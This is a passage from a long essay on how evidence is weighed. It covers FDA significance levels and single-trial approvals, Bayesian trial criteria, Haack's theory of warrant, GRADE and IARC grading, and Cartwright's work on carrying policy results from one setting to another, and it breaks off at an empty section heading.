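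The FDA also relates the significance level to the prior probability that the drug works. The agency warns that if scientists do not understand the disease or the drug's mechanism well, a single trial at 0.025 may let through too many ineffective drugs. The draft contains no figures, but the table shows how large the adjustment could be. When half the candidates work, 2.7% of single-trial successes are false. To keep the share that low when only a tenth work, the FDA would have to cut the significance level to about 0.003, one-ninth of the usual level.

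For some diseases the FDA may relax the significance level instead. Since 1988 its regulations have called for broad scientific judgment in applying the standard to drugs for life-threatening and severely debilitating illnesses, and many patients have told the agency that they would accept less certainty in return for earlier access. Under the draft, the FDA would consider the disease's severity, its rarity and the lack of other treatments together. (US law counts a disease as rare if it affects fewer than 200,000 people in the country.) The agency may then accept a significance level above 0.025, or weaker confirmatory evidence. If a single faulty gene causes a disease, for example, laboratory evidence that the drug corrects the fault may be enough to confirm the result of a single trial. In a separate consultation on rare-disease trials, most commenters supported flexibility, and a few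 asked the FDA to reconsider its focus on randomized trials, according to RAPS's *Docket commenters call for flexibility in rare disease trial design and evidence*.

The FDA says every drug must still meet the substantial-evidence standard. But weaker evidence will meet it for a rare fatal disease than for a common mild one, so the standard is graded in practice even though its wording is fixed. The draft adjusts the level for a drug's prior probability of working and for whether patients have alternatives, but it doesn't explain what to do when these adjustments conflict. For example, a drug for a fatal brain disease that nobody understands has a low prior probability, which calls for a stricter level, but its patients have no alternatives, which calls for a looser one.

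### Stating success as a probability

A significance level describes how often useless drugs succeed. Doctors and regulators usually want to know how probable it is that this drug works. In January 2026 the agency published FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), another draft, which covers trials designed to answer that question. Researchers start with a prior distribution, which sets out how probable different sizes of effect were before the trial, and use Bayes' theorem to update it with the results. The trial succeeds if

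Pr(d > a) > c,

where d is the size of the drug's effect, a is the smallest effect that would count as a benefit, and c is the required probability. Suppose the FDA and a company agree that a blood-pressure drug must have more than a 95% probability of lowering pressure by more than 5 points. A result of 97% passes and one of 93% fails. The reported probability shows how strong the evidence is, but the decision still depends on a threshold.

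There are several ways to choose c. If the prior distribution accurately summarizes what scientists knew beforehand, the FDA can take the resulting probability at face value. When a drug has a 98% probability of working, the agency can judge whether a 2% chance that it doesn't is small enough for the disease in question. This method automatically accounts for the prior probability. In the simplified example of 1,000 drugs, a drug that succeeds in one trial has a 97% probability of working if half the candidates work, but only 80% if a tenth do. With c at 95%, one successful trial would be enough for approval only in the first case.

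The result is only as reliable as the prior distribution, and a company has reason to prefer an optimistic one. The FDA wants the company to specify and justify the prior before the trial, and to examine what would happen if it conflicted with the new data. If several related drugs have already failed, a skeptical prior may be appropriate. Earlier data can also help a company, as with Rebyota, a treatment made from donated stool that prevents recurrent gut infections. Researchers formally combined data from a late-stage trial with data from an earlier one, and the FDA approved the treatment in 2022.

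The agency can instead set c so that a useless drug would succeed no more than 2.5% of the time. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026) describes a dispute among statisticians about this limit. Frank Harrell, a critic of the limit, argues that combining the two approaches causes confusion, because people deciding about a drug need the probability that it works, not how often useless drugs would succeed in the long run. Critics also say that the limit can make the threshold too strict, so that working drugs are lost. The argument for the limit is that regulators can check the error rate without first agreeing on how likely the drug was to work. FDA staff may agree to do without the limit, especially when the prior draws on outside data.

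European regulators appear more cautious than the FDA, whose draft treats computer simulation as a normal way to check complicated designs. *Adaptive designs in clinical trials* examines the European Medicines Agency's advice and approvals for trials whose design can change as results come in. The agency clearly prefers methods that are mathematically proven to control the rate of false positives. A company that can show this control only through simulation needs a special justification, particularly if a design with a proof is available.

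### Setting the significance level from the burden of disease

The January draft also mentions choosing the success criterion that minimizes the expected harm from both kinds of mistake. Kaplan takes the same approach to criminal verdicts.

Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, worked out what such a policy would require for particular diseases. They estimated the relative harms of the two mistakes from a study of the burden of disease in the United States, then looked for the trial design with the lowest expected harm. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and for which they assumed no existing therapy, the best significance level was 27.9%, about eleven times the usual 2.5%. For less deadly conditions such as prostate cancer, the best level can be stricter than 2.5%. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) published a later version under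 the same title.

A significance level of 27.9% can be justified when a trial is small. Suppose researchers can enroll only enough patients to detect a working drug half the time at the 2.5% level. At 27.9% they would detect it about 92% of the time. If 1,000 drugs went through such trials and half of them worked, regulators using the looser level would approve about 208 more working drugs and 127 more useless ones. The change would be worthwhile if missing a working drug were at least 0.6 times as bad as approving a useless one, which is easy to believe when the patients are dying and have no other treatment.

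The answer changes if only a tenth of the drugs work. The looser level would then let through about 42 more working drugs and 229 more useless ones, so it would be justified only if missing a working drug were at least about 5.5 times as bad as approving a useless one. This comparison is one way to settle the conflict in the June draft between low prior probability and severe disease, although somebody still has to estimate the probability that a drug works and how bad each error would be.

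The calculation also leaves out how companies would respond. At a level of 27.9%, a company that tested four useless drugs could expect about one of them to pass. Such easy approval might lead companies to test more weak candidates, which would lower the prior probability used to set the level. Kaplow's argument that the standard of proof affects which cases come to court applies here too. A lenient level therefore makes most sense for diseases where companies have good scientific reasons for the drugs they test, and where useless drugs would not displace better treatments.

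### How many trials approvals have rested on

The FDA was approving most new drugs on the basis of single trials well before the 2026 article and draft. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Narayan, Irvin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the novel drugs approved from 2016 to 2024. In 2016, 59.1% of approvals were based on three or more trials. By 2021 that share had fallen to 11.8%, and 76.5% were based on one. In 2024, 69.4% were based on one trial and 5.6% on three or more.

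Other counts for 2024 are similar. *Clinical Trial Evidence Supporting FDA Approval of Novel Agents in 2024* found that 72% of 54 drugs had a single pivotal trial (a trial on which the FDA mainly bases its decision). BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* cites AgencyIQ's figure of 66%, which covers only approvals by the FDA's main drug center.

The size of the earlier fall is less certain. Narayan and colleagues also cite a history of drug approval in which the share of approvals supported by two pivotal trials fell from about 81% in the mid-1990s to about 53% in 2015–2017. That is hard to reconcile with their finding that 59.1% of drugs in 2016 had three or more, unless the researchers counted trials differently. The gap may arise because Narayan and colleagues included closely related studies that the FDA cited in its reasons. They also had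 less time to find studies of the most recent drugs. Both sets of figures show a decline, but the drop from 59.1% to 5.6% may exaggerate it.

Companies also now develop more drugs for cancer and rare diseases, where single trials were already common, so a change in FDA practice may explain only part of the decline. Narayan and colleagues do not claim that any particular law caused the decline or that the decline has harmed patients. They are now tracking safety warnings and withdrawals, but it is too early to tell whether it has.

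The number of trials behind an approval is a poor measure of their quality. *Analysis of Supportive Evidence for US Food and Drug Administration Approvals* (Mitra-Majumdar, Gunter and colleagues, 2022) examined the 75 pivotal trials behind 49 drugs that the FDA approved in 2020. More than three-quarters were randomized and nearly two-thirds were blinded, but nearly half used a surrogate as a main outcome. *Assessment of Clinical Trials Supporting US Food and Drug Administration Approval* compared drugs approved in 1995–1997, 2005–2007 and 2015–2017. The later approvals relied on fewer pivotal trials, which were longer but less rigorously designed. This suggests that companies were not replacing two ordinary trials with one excellent trial, since that change should have made the designs more rigorous.

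### Whether one trial should be the starting point

Makary and Prasad argued that running more trials cannot make up for running them poorly. If the comparison group gets substandard care, or researchers choose their analysis after seeing the data, even four trials can mislead. They also said that modern biology offers other ways to be confident in a drug, and that a single pivotal trial can cost $30 million to $150 million. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug center for more than 20 years, told the Associated Press that the change made sense because, as scientists come to understand a disease better, they do not always need two trials.

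They are right about bad trials, but they don't show that one good trial is enough. Good design reduces the errors that researchers know about, while a second trial with a different design can also expose errors that nobody noticed. A single trial would also need almost as many patients as two trials combined to guard equally well against chance results. Companies therefore save a lot only if the FDA accepts more false positives, or if other evidence has already made the drug likely to work, in which case the saving is justified.

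Deva Puranam, a former head of quality investigations at the drugmaker Viatris, fears that the FDA will mistake outlier results for breakthroughs. He would accept one trial if it were larger, more diverse and more rigorous than usual. Such a trial is close to the highly persuasive trial in the June draft, so much depends on how strictly FDA staff apply the word "highly".

People in the industry disagree about how much will change. Kristen Hege, a former cancer-drug executive at Bristol Myers Squibb, told BioSpace that she had not run two trials for an approval since the 1990s. The consultant Steven Grossman doubted that single-trial approvals would increase much but thought the balance of power would shift. He said FDA staff would now have to tell a company that it needed a second trial, whereas companies used to have to explain why one was enough. By law the company still has the burden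 of proof, but a reviewer with doubts may find it harder to ask for more evidence when the agency's leaders have called one trial the default.

Woodcock expects the main effect to be on drugs for common diseases, since the FDA already approved many drugs for cancer and rare diseases on one trial. The case for a single trial is generally weakest for common diseases, because companies can find enough patients for a second trial, patients can often take an existing drug in the meantime, and a useless drug could reach millions of people. A second trial may still add little for some of these drugs that have a high prior probability of working, such as the sixth member of a well-understood class. But for a new kind of psychiatric drug whose mechanism nobody understands, the FDA would have good reason to ask for a second trial with a different design, or at least a much stricter significance level.

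A regulator could also approve a drug on one trial and require another afterward. Regulators often do this under accelerated approval, a faster route for drugs that treat serious diseases. This approach works only if companies finish the later studies. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, found in FDA records that many studies the agency had ordered after approval were behind schedule or overdue.

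## Grading the strength of a body of evidence

FDA reviewers consider how strong the evidence for a drug is, but they must either approve it or not, and approval alone does not show whether the evidence easily met the standard or barely met it. An assessor can instead describe the strength of the evidence and leave the decision for later. That requires an account of what makes one body of evidence stronger than another.

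### Support, security and completeness

Susan Haack's objection to excluding scientific evidence item by item comes from a broader theory, which she sets out in *Problems and Projects in the Theory (and Practice) of Evidence Law* (2013). She calls the degree to which evidence justifies a claim the claim's "warrant", and compares judging warrant to solving a crossword. A solver can trust an entry more if it fits the clue and the crossing entries, if those entries are reasonable in their own right, and if much of the puzzle is complete.

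A claim's warrant depends on how well the evidence supports it, how secure that evidence is independently of the claim, and how much of the relevant evidence is included. For Haack, evidence supports a claim to the degree that the two fit together in an explanation.

Betty Smith's lawsuit shows how evidence can be strong in one respect and weak in another. Rapid Transit's franchise on the street gave her claim some support. That evidence would be secure if it came from a careful search of the licensing records, but not if it came from whoever answered the phone at the town hall. Even perfect records would not show, for example, whether unlicensed buses used the street, whether another company's buses took a shortcut along it, or whether Rapid Transit's drivers were on strike that day. Haack therefore agrees with the court that Smith had not proved her case.

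Haack thinks legal standards of proof are degrees of warrant. Judges tell jurors to be persuaded by the evidence, so a juror's private confidence is not enough. In the Sixth Circuit, judges also tell jurors that a reasonable doubt may arise from a lack of evidence, which fits the third part of Haack's theory.

### Whether degrees of warrant are probabilities

Haack's theory does not guarantee that two bodies of evidence can be ranked by strength. Suppose one case relies on two genuine documents but leaves much uninvestigated, while another follows a thorough investigation but depends on a witness who has lied before. The first is more secure and the second more complete, and the theory does not determine which is stronger overall. Any two probabilities can be ranked, and this difference is Haack's main reason for denying that degrees of warrant are mathematical probabilities.

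Another of her reasons is that the probabilities of a claim and its denial must add up to 1, but when there is hardly any evidence, neither may be warranted. She also argues that several pieces of evidence can together justify a conclusion that none of them justifies alone, whereas the probability that two claims are both true is never higher than the probability of either one.

Bayesians, who measure support for a claim by its probability and update it with Bayes' theorem, have an answer to each point. They reply that the last one confuses combining evidence with combining claims. Three independent studies can raise the probability of a single claim more than any one of them does alone, as in the earlier example of a chemical and a disease. Bayesians can represent near-total ignorance with a wide range of probabilities instead of a single figure. As for ranking, a jury has to combine the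 three considerations somehow, because it must decide whether the evidence meets the standard.

Bayesians can also quantify how insecure a piece of evidence is. The attendant's log in Wells's bus experiment was right 80% of the time, so an entry for a blue bus had a likelihood ratio of 4. If there were an even chance that somebody had invented the entry by tossing a coin, it would read "blue" with a probability of 65% after a blue bus (half of 80% plus half of 50%) and 35% after a grey one. The ratio would fall to about 1.9.

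Haack also cites the English case of Raymond Easton. Strong DNA evidence linked him to a crime that his advanced Parkinson's disease made him physically incapable of committing. The case is a good argument against treating a laboratory's figure as the probability of guilt, but a weaker one against Bayesians, who would count his illness as further evidence, with a likelihood ratio close to zero.

The Bayesian replies answer the logical objections, but they don't supply the probabilities needed for the calculation. Nobody knows, for example, the chance that an attendant made up a log entry. A court can ask Haack's three questions without such figures. If it has the figures, it should still use the questions to check whether the calculation has left anything out.

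### The balance of evidence and its amount

The economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished the balance between the evidence for and against a claim from the total amount of relevant evidence, which he called its "weight". A single probability does not show the two separately. New evidence may raise or lower the probability, but it always adds to the weight.

Two probabilities can be equal even when one is based on much more knowledge than the other. Keynes illustrated this with balls in an urn. In a version of his example, a gambler knows that one urn is half white and half black. For a second urn, every proportion of white balls is equally likely. The probability of drawing a white ball is 50% for both. If the gambler draws a white ball from each urn and puts it back, the probability for the next draw stays at 50% for the first urn, because the gambler already knew its proportions, but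 rises to 67% for the second. After ten white balls in a row from each, the probabilities would be 50% and 92%.

There is no standard way to measure the amount of evidence. *Imprecise probability and the measurement of Keynes's 'Weight of arguments'* (Peden, 2018) defends a proposal by the philosopher Henry Kyburg to measure it by how precisely the evidence fixes the probability. On this approach, a body of evidence that puts a probability between 49% and 51% counts as larger than one that puts it between 30% and 70%, although both ranges center on 50%.

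Haack treats completeness as one ingredient of warrant, but Dale Nance argues in *The Burdens of Proof* (2016) that Keynes's "weight" need not be merely one ingredient in such an overall judgment. There is a good reason to keep weight separate. If four witnesses to an accident have not yet testified, and nobody is hiding them, a court has reason to hear them before deciding, even though it has no reason to think they would favor the defendant. Keynes himself was unsure how much his distinction mattered in practice, because he struggled to think of a clear example in which the amount of evidence should change a decision. He also found no principle for when to stop collecting evidence.

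### Likelihood ratios in words

Suppose one of 101 people left a shoe mark at a burglary, and the police have no reason to suspect any of them more than the others. The prior odds that any one of them left it are 1 to 100. A forensic examiner then finds that the mark is 1,000 times as probable if a particular suspect left it than if somebody else did. Multiplying the prior odds by 1,000 gives 10 to 1, a probability of about 91% that the suspect left the mark.

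Many examiners put such ratios into words, partly because they can seldom calculate them exactly. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes recommended a scale like this in 2015:

| Likelihood ratio | Support for the claim over its alternative |
|---|---|
| 2 to 10 | Weak |
| 10 to 100 | Moderate |
| 100 to 1,000 | Moderately strong |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Strong |
| 10,000 to 1 million | Very strong |
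| Over 1 million | Extremely strong |

The words describe the strength of the evidence, not the probability of the claim. If 10,001 people could have left the shoe mark, the same finding would raise the odds from 1:10,000 to only 1:10, a probability of about 9%. The examiner would report "strong support" in both cases. A juror who hears only the words also cannot work out the combined strength of several findings. For example, two independent findings with ratios of 50 each give moderate support, but their combined ratio is 2,500, which is strong support.

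Kristy Martire and colleagues tested how people interpret these reports in 2013. In the first of two experiments, 494 people read about a theft trial in which an expert said, in words or numbers, that the evidence gave the prosecution low, moderate or high support. People changed their minds much less than Bayes' theorem requires. Those given weak evidence of guilt tended to become *less* confident that the defendant was guilty, especially when the expert used words. They may have expected a prosecutor's expert to offer stronger evidence, and so took "weak support" as favoring the defense.

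In 2015, William Thompson and Eryn Newman found another common error, which was confusing the probability of the evidence with the probability that the suspect was its source. Using numbers does not prevent this mistake, but an examiner could make it less likely by stating the ratio and showing how it changes several prior probabilities, as with the 101 and 10,001 people above.

### How GRADE rates medical evidence

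Medical researchers often use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to sort evidence into four levels, and rarely try to put a likelihood ratio on a whole set of trials. *Guidance to Best Tools and Practices for Systematic Reviews* describes the level as reviewers' confidence that an estimate represents the true effect on a particular outcome. The same drug can therefore have high-certainty evidence about deaths and low-certainty evidence about pain. GRADE has a separate procedure for deciding how strongly to recommend a treatment.

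Randomized trials start at "high" and other studies of treatments start at "low". Reviewers then consider five reasons for lowering the level:

- **Risk of bias:** the studies lack safeguards such as blinding.
- **Imprecision:** chance alone leaves too much doubt about the size of the effect.
- **Inconsistency:** the studies disagree in ways that nobody can explain.
- **Indirectness:** the studies involve different patients, treatments or outcomes from those in question.
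- **Publication bias:** researchers or companies may have left unfavorable results unpublished.

Reviewers can give evidence from well-conducted non-randomized studies a higher rating if the effect is large, if larger doses have larger effects, or if the remaining differences between the groups would probably have hidden some of the effect.

*The Effectiveness of Therapeutic Exercise Interventions With Virtual Reality*, a review of stroke rehabilitation, quotes the definitions of the four levels. "High" means reviewers are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate. "Moderate" means the true effect is probably close to the estimate but could be substantially different. "Low" means it may well be substantially different, and "very low" means it is probably substantially different.

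The starting levels have exceptions. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025), part of a series that simplifies the system, describes a study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy. Within 30 days, 1.64 per 1,000 had intestinal bleeding and 0.85 per 1,000 had a perforation. The study had no comparison group, which would normally put its evidence at "very low" certainty. But these injuries hardly ever happen to people who have not had the procedure, so the study gives high-certainty evidence of the harm.

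The lack of a safeguard such as blinding also matters more in some trials than in others. If doctors in a heart-failure trial know who is getting the new drug, they may give other powerful treatments to one group more than the other, changing the number of deaths. In a multiple sclerosis trial, doctors have few other treatments that could affect deaths, so the lack of blinding is less worrying.

*Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) works through a rating of the evidence on corticosteroids for pneumonia. A combined analysis of randomized trials found 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with a 95% confidence interval from 52 fewer to 6 fewer. The evidence starts with a rating of "high". If the reviewers find no bias, inconsistency, indirectness or unpublished trials, only imprecision is left to consider.

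If the reviewers are asking only whether the drugs prevent any deaths, the rating stays at "high" because the interval excludes zero. To judge whether the benefit is large enough to matter, they must first choose the smallest difference that patients would consider important. If they choose 10 deaths per 1,000, the rating falls to "moderate" because the interval includes smaller benefits, but it stays at "high" if they choose 5, since the whole interval is above that threshold. If trials with a high risk of bias had dominated the analysis, the reviewers would usually have lowered the rating by another level.

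Reviewers usually lower the rating by two levels if the confidence interval includes both an important benefit and an important harm. They may also lower it when the interval looks reassuring but the effect is surprisingly large and comes from few patients, since small studies can show large effects by chance.

### How the cancer agency classifies hazards

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, grades evidence for a different purpose. Its expert groups ask whether a substance or activity can cause cancer at all. They assess studies of people, studies of animals and evidence about the biological mechanism separately, and then combine the three under rules that the agency last revised in 2019. In outline, the rules are:

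| Group | Meaning | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carcinogenic to humans | Sufficient evidence in people, or sufficient evidence in animals plus strong evidence of a cancer mechanism in exposed people |
| 2A | Probably carcinogenic | At least two of: limited evidence in people, sufficient evidence in animals, strong evidence of a mechanism |
| 2B | Possibly carcinogenic | One of those three |
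| 3 | Not classifiable | None of them |

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) groups substances and activities by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer, not by how dangerous they are. Its terms "probably carcinogenic" and "possibly carcinogenic" do not stand for particular probabilities. In 2015, IARC put processed meat in Group 1, which also includes tobacco. It estimated that eating 50 grams of processed meat a day raises the risk of bowel cancer by about 18%, whereas smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer many times over.

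In 2019 the NutriRECS panel used GRADE to assess much of the same research on meat. It rated the certainty of the evidence as low or very low and suggested that adults need not eat less processed meat, which angered many nutrition scientists. The two ratings are compatible because IARC assessed whether processed meat can cause cancer, while the panel assessed how confident anyone could be about the benefit of eating less of it.

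The systems also treat studies without randomization differently. GRADE initially rates their evidence as "low". IARC accepts them as sufficient evidence if its experts can rule out chance, bias and confounding with reasonable confidence. IARC's approach makes more sense for suspected carcinogens, because nobody can ethically assign people at random to breathe asbestos. A GRADE panel can rate the evidence for such a hazard as high only by upgrading it from "low", which is difficult when the effect is as modest as 18%.

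### Whether raters agree

A grade is not much use if it depends on who assigns it. In *From the Trenches* (2012), Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues had pairs of experienced reviewers independently apply GRADE to the evidence in three large reviews. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. For the overall grade, kappa was 0.44 in a review of treatments for infants' lung infections and 0.18 in one on pain after hip fractures. In the third review, on shoulder injuries, the raters agreed 58% of the time.

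The raters had the most consistent trouble with precision, where agreement (kappa) was about 0.2 in all three reviews. Judging precision requires a threshold for an important effect, and doctors often had no accepted threshold. The raters also disagreed about the lowest grades. Some gave "low" to any claim with at least one study and kept "very low" for claims with none.

Other researchers have found better agreement. *Automating Quality Assessment of Medical Evidence in Systematic Reviews*, which summarizes several studies, puts agreement on the overall grade between fair and substantial, depending partly on the raters' experience. In *Concerns of Using Large Language Models in Health Care Research and Practice*, one reviewer rated evidence alongside three colleagues in turn, with kappas of 0.5, 0.75 and 1. A difference of one level between two reviews is therefore weak evidence of a real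 difference, unless the same team rated both.

### Whether higher grades predict stable findings

If the grades mean what their definitions suggest, later studies should change high-grade estimates less often than low-grade ones. Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans (2015), in *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades*, tested this on 160 bodies of evidence, using a version of GRADE whose lowest level is "insufficient". In an earlier survey, experts had expected at least 86% of high-grade estimates to remain stable and no more than 33% of insufficient ones. By the strictest of three definitions of stability, 71% of high-grade estimates and 54% of insufficient ones remained stable.

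The researchers also calculated how well the grades separated estimates that lasted from those that changed. Given one estimate of each kind, picked at random, choosing the one with the higher grade would identify the one that lasted 56% to 58% of the time. A perfect system would be right every time, and a useless one half the time. Expecting fewer top-grade estimates to last, and more of those with the two lowest grades, would have brought the predictions closer to the results without making the grades better at separating the two kinds. Only 17 of the 160 bodies of evidence had the top grade, so the figure for that grade is rough.

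Later work is more favorable, at least to the top grade. *High quality (certainty) evidence changes less often than low‐quality evidence* (Djulbegovic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022) supports the claim in its title, but reports no systematic difference between the grades in the size of the estimated effects. A low grade is therefore a reason to doubt an estimate, but it doesn't show whether the estimate is too high or too low.

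In *What is the probability that higher vs lower quality of evidence represents true effects*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues compared 150 pairs of analyses from before and after an update. They counted an estimate as probably true if the update barely changed it. When they allowed a 10% margin, the chance that an estimate met this test fell by about 20% with each step down the evidence quality scale. With a 5% margin, the steady decline was less clear, but 53% of high-grade estimates still met the test, compared with 25% of all the others.

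Stability is an imperfect test of truth, because trials that share a flaw can keep producing the same wrong answer. An estimate may also remain stable because researchers have added little new data. These problems could make low-grade evidence look more reliable than it is, which may explain part of Gartlehner's result. For now, the distinction between "high" and the lower grades is more trustworthy than the distinctions among the three lower grades.

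### Whether categories bring thresholds back

A critic could say that GRADE replaces one arbitrary line with several. Reviewers have to decide where "low" risk of bias ends and "high" begins, although Guyatt and colleagues acknowledge that bias is a matter of degree. They describe three review teams. One labeled a study high-risk if it failed on a single item, another required two of seven, and the third required three of eight. Guyatt and colleagues consider a threshold of one or two failed items reasonable but a higher one questionable. They doubt that anyone will establish the right number, because nobody knows how often a risk of bias turns into actual bias.

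The corticosteroid example shows that grades can make a small difference in probability look much larger. The claim that the drugs prevent at least 5 deaths per 1,000 gets a grade of "high", and the claim that they prevent at least 10 gets "moderate". A rough calculation from the confidence interval, ignoring any earlier evidence, gives these claims probabilities of about 98% and about 95%.

Part of this difference is legitimate, because the two grades apply to different claims. The same evidence supports "at least 5" better than it supports "at least 10". A grade is therefore hard to interpret unless the reviewers state which claim it applies to. Guyatt and colleagues add that the choice of an important difference should reflect patients' values, so the rating already includes a judgment about what matters before anyone decides whether to use the drug.

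Even with these faults, four levels preserve more information than two. A mistake near a boundary changes the rating by one level instead of reversing the result, as it would near a pass mark. GRADE reviewers can also publish the estimate, the confidence interval and their reasons for each change to the rating, so that a reader who prefers a threshold of 5 deaths to one of 10 can redo it. The advantage over a pass mark disappears if an insurer pays only for treatments rated "high", because the boundary between "high" and "moderate" then becomes a pass mark and the reviewers' close calls determine who gets treated.

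## Judging evidence by the use to be made of it

School officials who read about a successful tutoring program want to know whether it will work in their own schools. Researchers can rate the evidence that it worked in the schools they studied, but even the highest rating doesn't establish that it will work elsewhere. Practice-oriented accounts judge evidence by the decision at hand, and on these accounts a ranking of study types can't by itself determine whether evidence is sufficient. GRADE partly allows for this by marking down indirect evidence, but a lower rating doesn't show which difference between the settings matters or whether anyone could address it.

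### From "it worked there" to "it will work here"

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright (2012), in *Will This Policy Work for You?*, complains that people who promote randomized trials confuse three claims: that a policy works somewhere, that it works in general, and that it will work for us. A good trial can establish only the first. Her explanation of why begins with what a trial measures.

Let Y be one person's outcome, and let X be 1 if that person gets the program and 0 if not. Then

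Y = a + bX + W,

where b is the change the program makes for that person, and a and W cover everything else. Random assignment makes a and W the same on average in both groups, so the difference between the groups' average outcomes is the average of b. If that average is above zero, the program helped at least some people in the trial. But b varies from person to person, because it depends on the other conditions the program needs in order to have an effect.

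Suppose tutoring raises a child's reading score by 10 points if someone at home helps the child practice, and lowers it by 2 if nobody does, because the child misses ordinary lessons. In a trial where 80% of the children get help at home, the average gain is 7.6 points. In a district where only 10% get help, the same program lowers the average score by 0.8 points. The trial was accurate, and a larger one in the same schools would give the same average.

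In 2003 the US Department of Education advised schools to look for successful trials in at least two typical settings, including one similar to their own. Cartwright finds such advice vague because it doesn't say which similarities matter. Following it can also be wasteful. A district that copied the trial's mix of children would tutor the one in five whom tutoring harms. It would do better to tutor only children with help at home, who gain 10 points each.

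*Knowing what we are talking about* (Cartwright, 2013) reduces the missing evidence to two facts. The policy must be able to play the same causal role in both places, and the new place must have the supporting factors it needs. Mexico's Progresa program, for example, paid mothers to take their children for health checks and send them to school. About thirty countries now have similar programs. Santiago Levy, who created Progresa, has said that such a program would obviously fail in many of the places that want one, and in some of them the clinics mothers would have to visit do not exist.

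### The same lessons in Tamil Nadu and Bangladesh

Cartwright's main case is a nutrition program in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, which provided food and health care and taught mothers to feed their children well on very little money. It covered rural districts with about 9 million people. Malnutrition fell significantly, and World Bank evaluators credited this program and other nutrition programs in the area with half to three-quarters of the fall.

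In 1995 the bank began a similar program in Bangladesh and made little effort to adapt the Indian design, according to *Warranting the use of causal claims* (2012). After six years, Save the Children UK found malnutrition just as common in areas with the program as in areas without it. The lessons had some effect, since caregivers in the program areas generally knew more about nutrition.

Families often gave the program's food to the child and the child's usual share to somebody else. Many of the mothers who attended the lessons also had little control over what their children ate, because in rural Bangladesh men did the shopping and a woman who lived with her mother-in-law usually had to defer to her in the home.

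Cartwright concludes that two places can share a causal principle even though the same program works in only one of them. Extra food and better knowledge may improve children's nutrition in both Tamil Nadu and Bangladesh. But the food handed out in Bangladesh often wasn't extra, as it was in Tamil Nadu. The knowledge also has to reach whoever buys and shares out the food, and that person has to put the child's interests first. In some Bangladeshi households, teaching mothers-in-law might have been closer to the Indian program than teaching mothers.

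Planners could probably have learned about the mothers-in-law before the failure, since the development economist Howard White learned about them from existing work by anthropologists. White also reported that in more conservative areas, women who lived with their mothers-in-law were significantly less likely to take part, as we would expect if the explanation were right.

Officials can also upset the supporting conditions by the way they introduce a policy. Smaller classes had helped pupils in an experiment in Tennessee. When California quickly cut class sizes statewide, its schools had to rush to hire many new teachers, and the quality of teaching fell. Cartwright and Stegenga (2011), in *A Theory of Evidence for Evidence-Based Policy*, suggest that careful planners might have foreseen this. They offer a similar explanation for why head injuries have not clearly fallen in places that made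 bicycle helmets compulsory, even though cyclists who wear helmets have fewer head injuries. Part of the reason may be that helmet wearers were already safer riders, or that traffic got heavier. But there is also some evidence that drivers leave less room for cyclists in helmets, and that these cyclists take more risks.

### Why a better trial may not help

Cartwright and Stegenga compare the argument for a policy to a towing chain, which is only as strong as its weakest link. Suppose officials are 99% sure that a tutoring program worked in its trial, but only 50% sure that their schools have what it needs. A rival program has weaker studies behind it, so they are 80% sure that it worked, but they are 90% sure that their schools have what it needs. If both claims must be true for a program to work, and the claims are independent, the first program has about a 50% chance of working and the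 rival has a 72% chance. Another trial of the first program could raise its chance by half a percentage point at most, so the officials would learn more by looking at their own schools. The comparison to a towing chain is, if anything, too generous, because several claims that are each fairly likely can still be unlikely to all be true, as in the builder's lawsuit.

How much local evidence a decision needs depends on the subject. One good experiment on the charge of an electron is enough for all electrons, as Cartwright (2011) points out, while the color of one bird only sometimes predicts the color of the next. Results probably carry over more reliably for drugs than for nutrition programs, because people's bodies differ less than their households do. The argument therefore weakens the case for ranking studies by type much more in social policy than in drug approval.

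### Evidence of a correlation and of a mechanism

Knowing how a treatment works helps people judge where it will work. In 2007 Federica Russo and Jon Williamson went further, arguing that to establish a cause in medicine, researchers normally have to show both that the supposed cause and effect are correlated and that some mechanism can account for the correlation. The University of Kent's *Evidential Pluralism* builds a wider theory on this thesis. It holds that assessors should examine studies of mechanisms alongside trials and other studies of association, because each kind of study can make up for a weakness in the other. A correlation may come from a hidden difference between two groups of patients, while a mechanism that works in the laboratory may be too weak to matter in the body, or another mechanism may cancel it out.

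Patients who had frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats. Many doctors relied on this mechanism and expected the drugs to save lives. But in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which reported its full results in 1991, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo. The drugs could also cause fatal heart rhythms. Under Russo and Williamson's thesis, doctors should not have concluded that the drugs saved lives, because nobody had yet shown that patients who took them lived longer.

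The thesis is harder to defend when the trials are strong and nobody understands the mechanism. Doctors had good reason to believe that aspirin relieved pain long before John Vane explained how in 1971. A defender can reply that researchers need evidence only that some mechanism exists, not knowledge of its details. *The feasibility and malleability of EBM+* treats tests of a specific mechanism as a more direct way to confirm that one exists, which leaves room for indirect ways. A large, consistent effect in several good trials might be enough to confirm it, but if so, requiring evidence of a mechanism adds little to requiring good trials.

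Evidence of a mechanism adds more when trials are few, which is why the FDA's June draft lets laboratory evidence about a faulty gene support a single trial. It also helps people apply a result in a new setting, which Williamson (2019), in *Establishing Causal Claims in Medicine*, counts as an advantage over current evidence-based medicine. The planners in Bangladesh, for instance, could have followed the food from the distribution center to the child's plate and asked who handled it on the way.

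### Starting from what courts do

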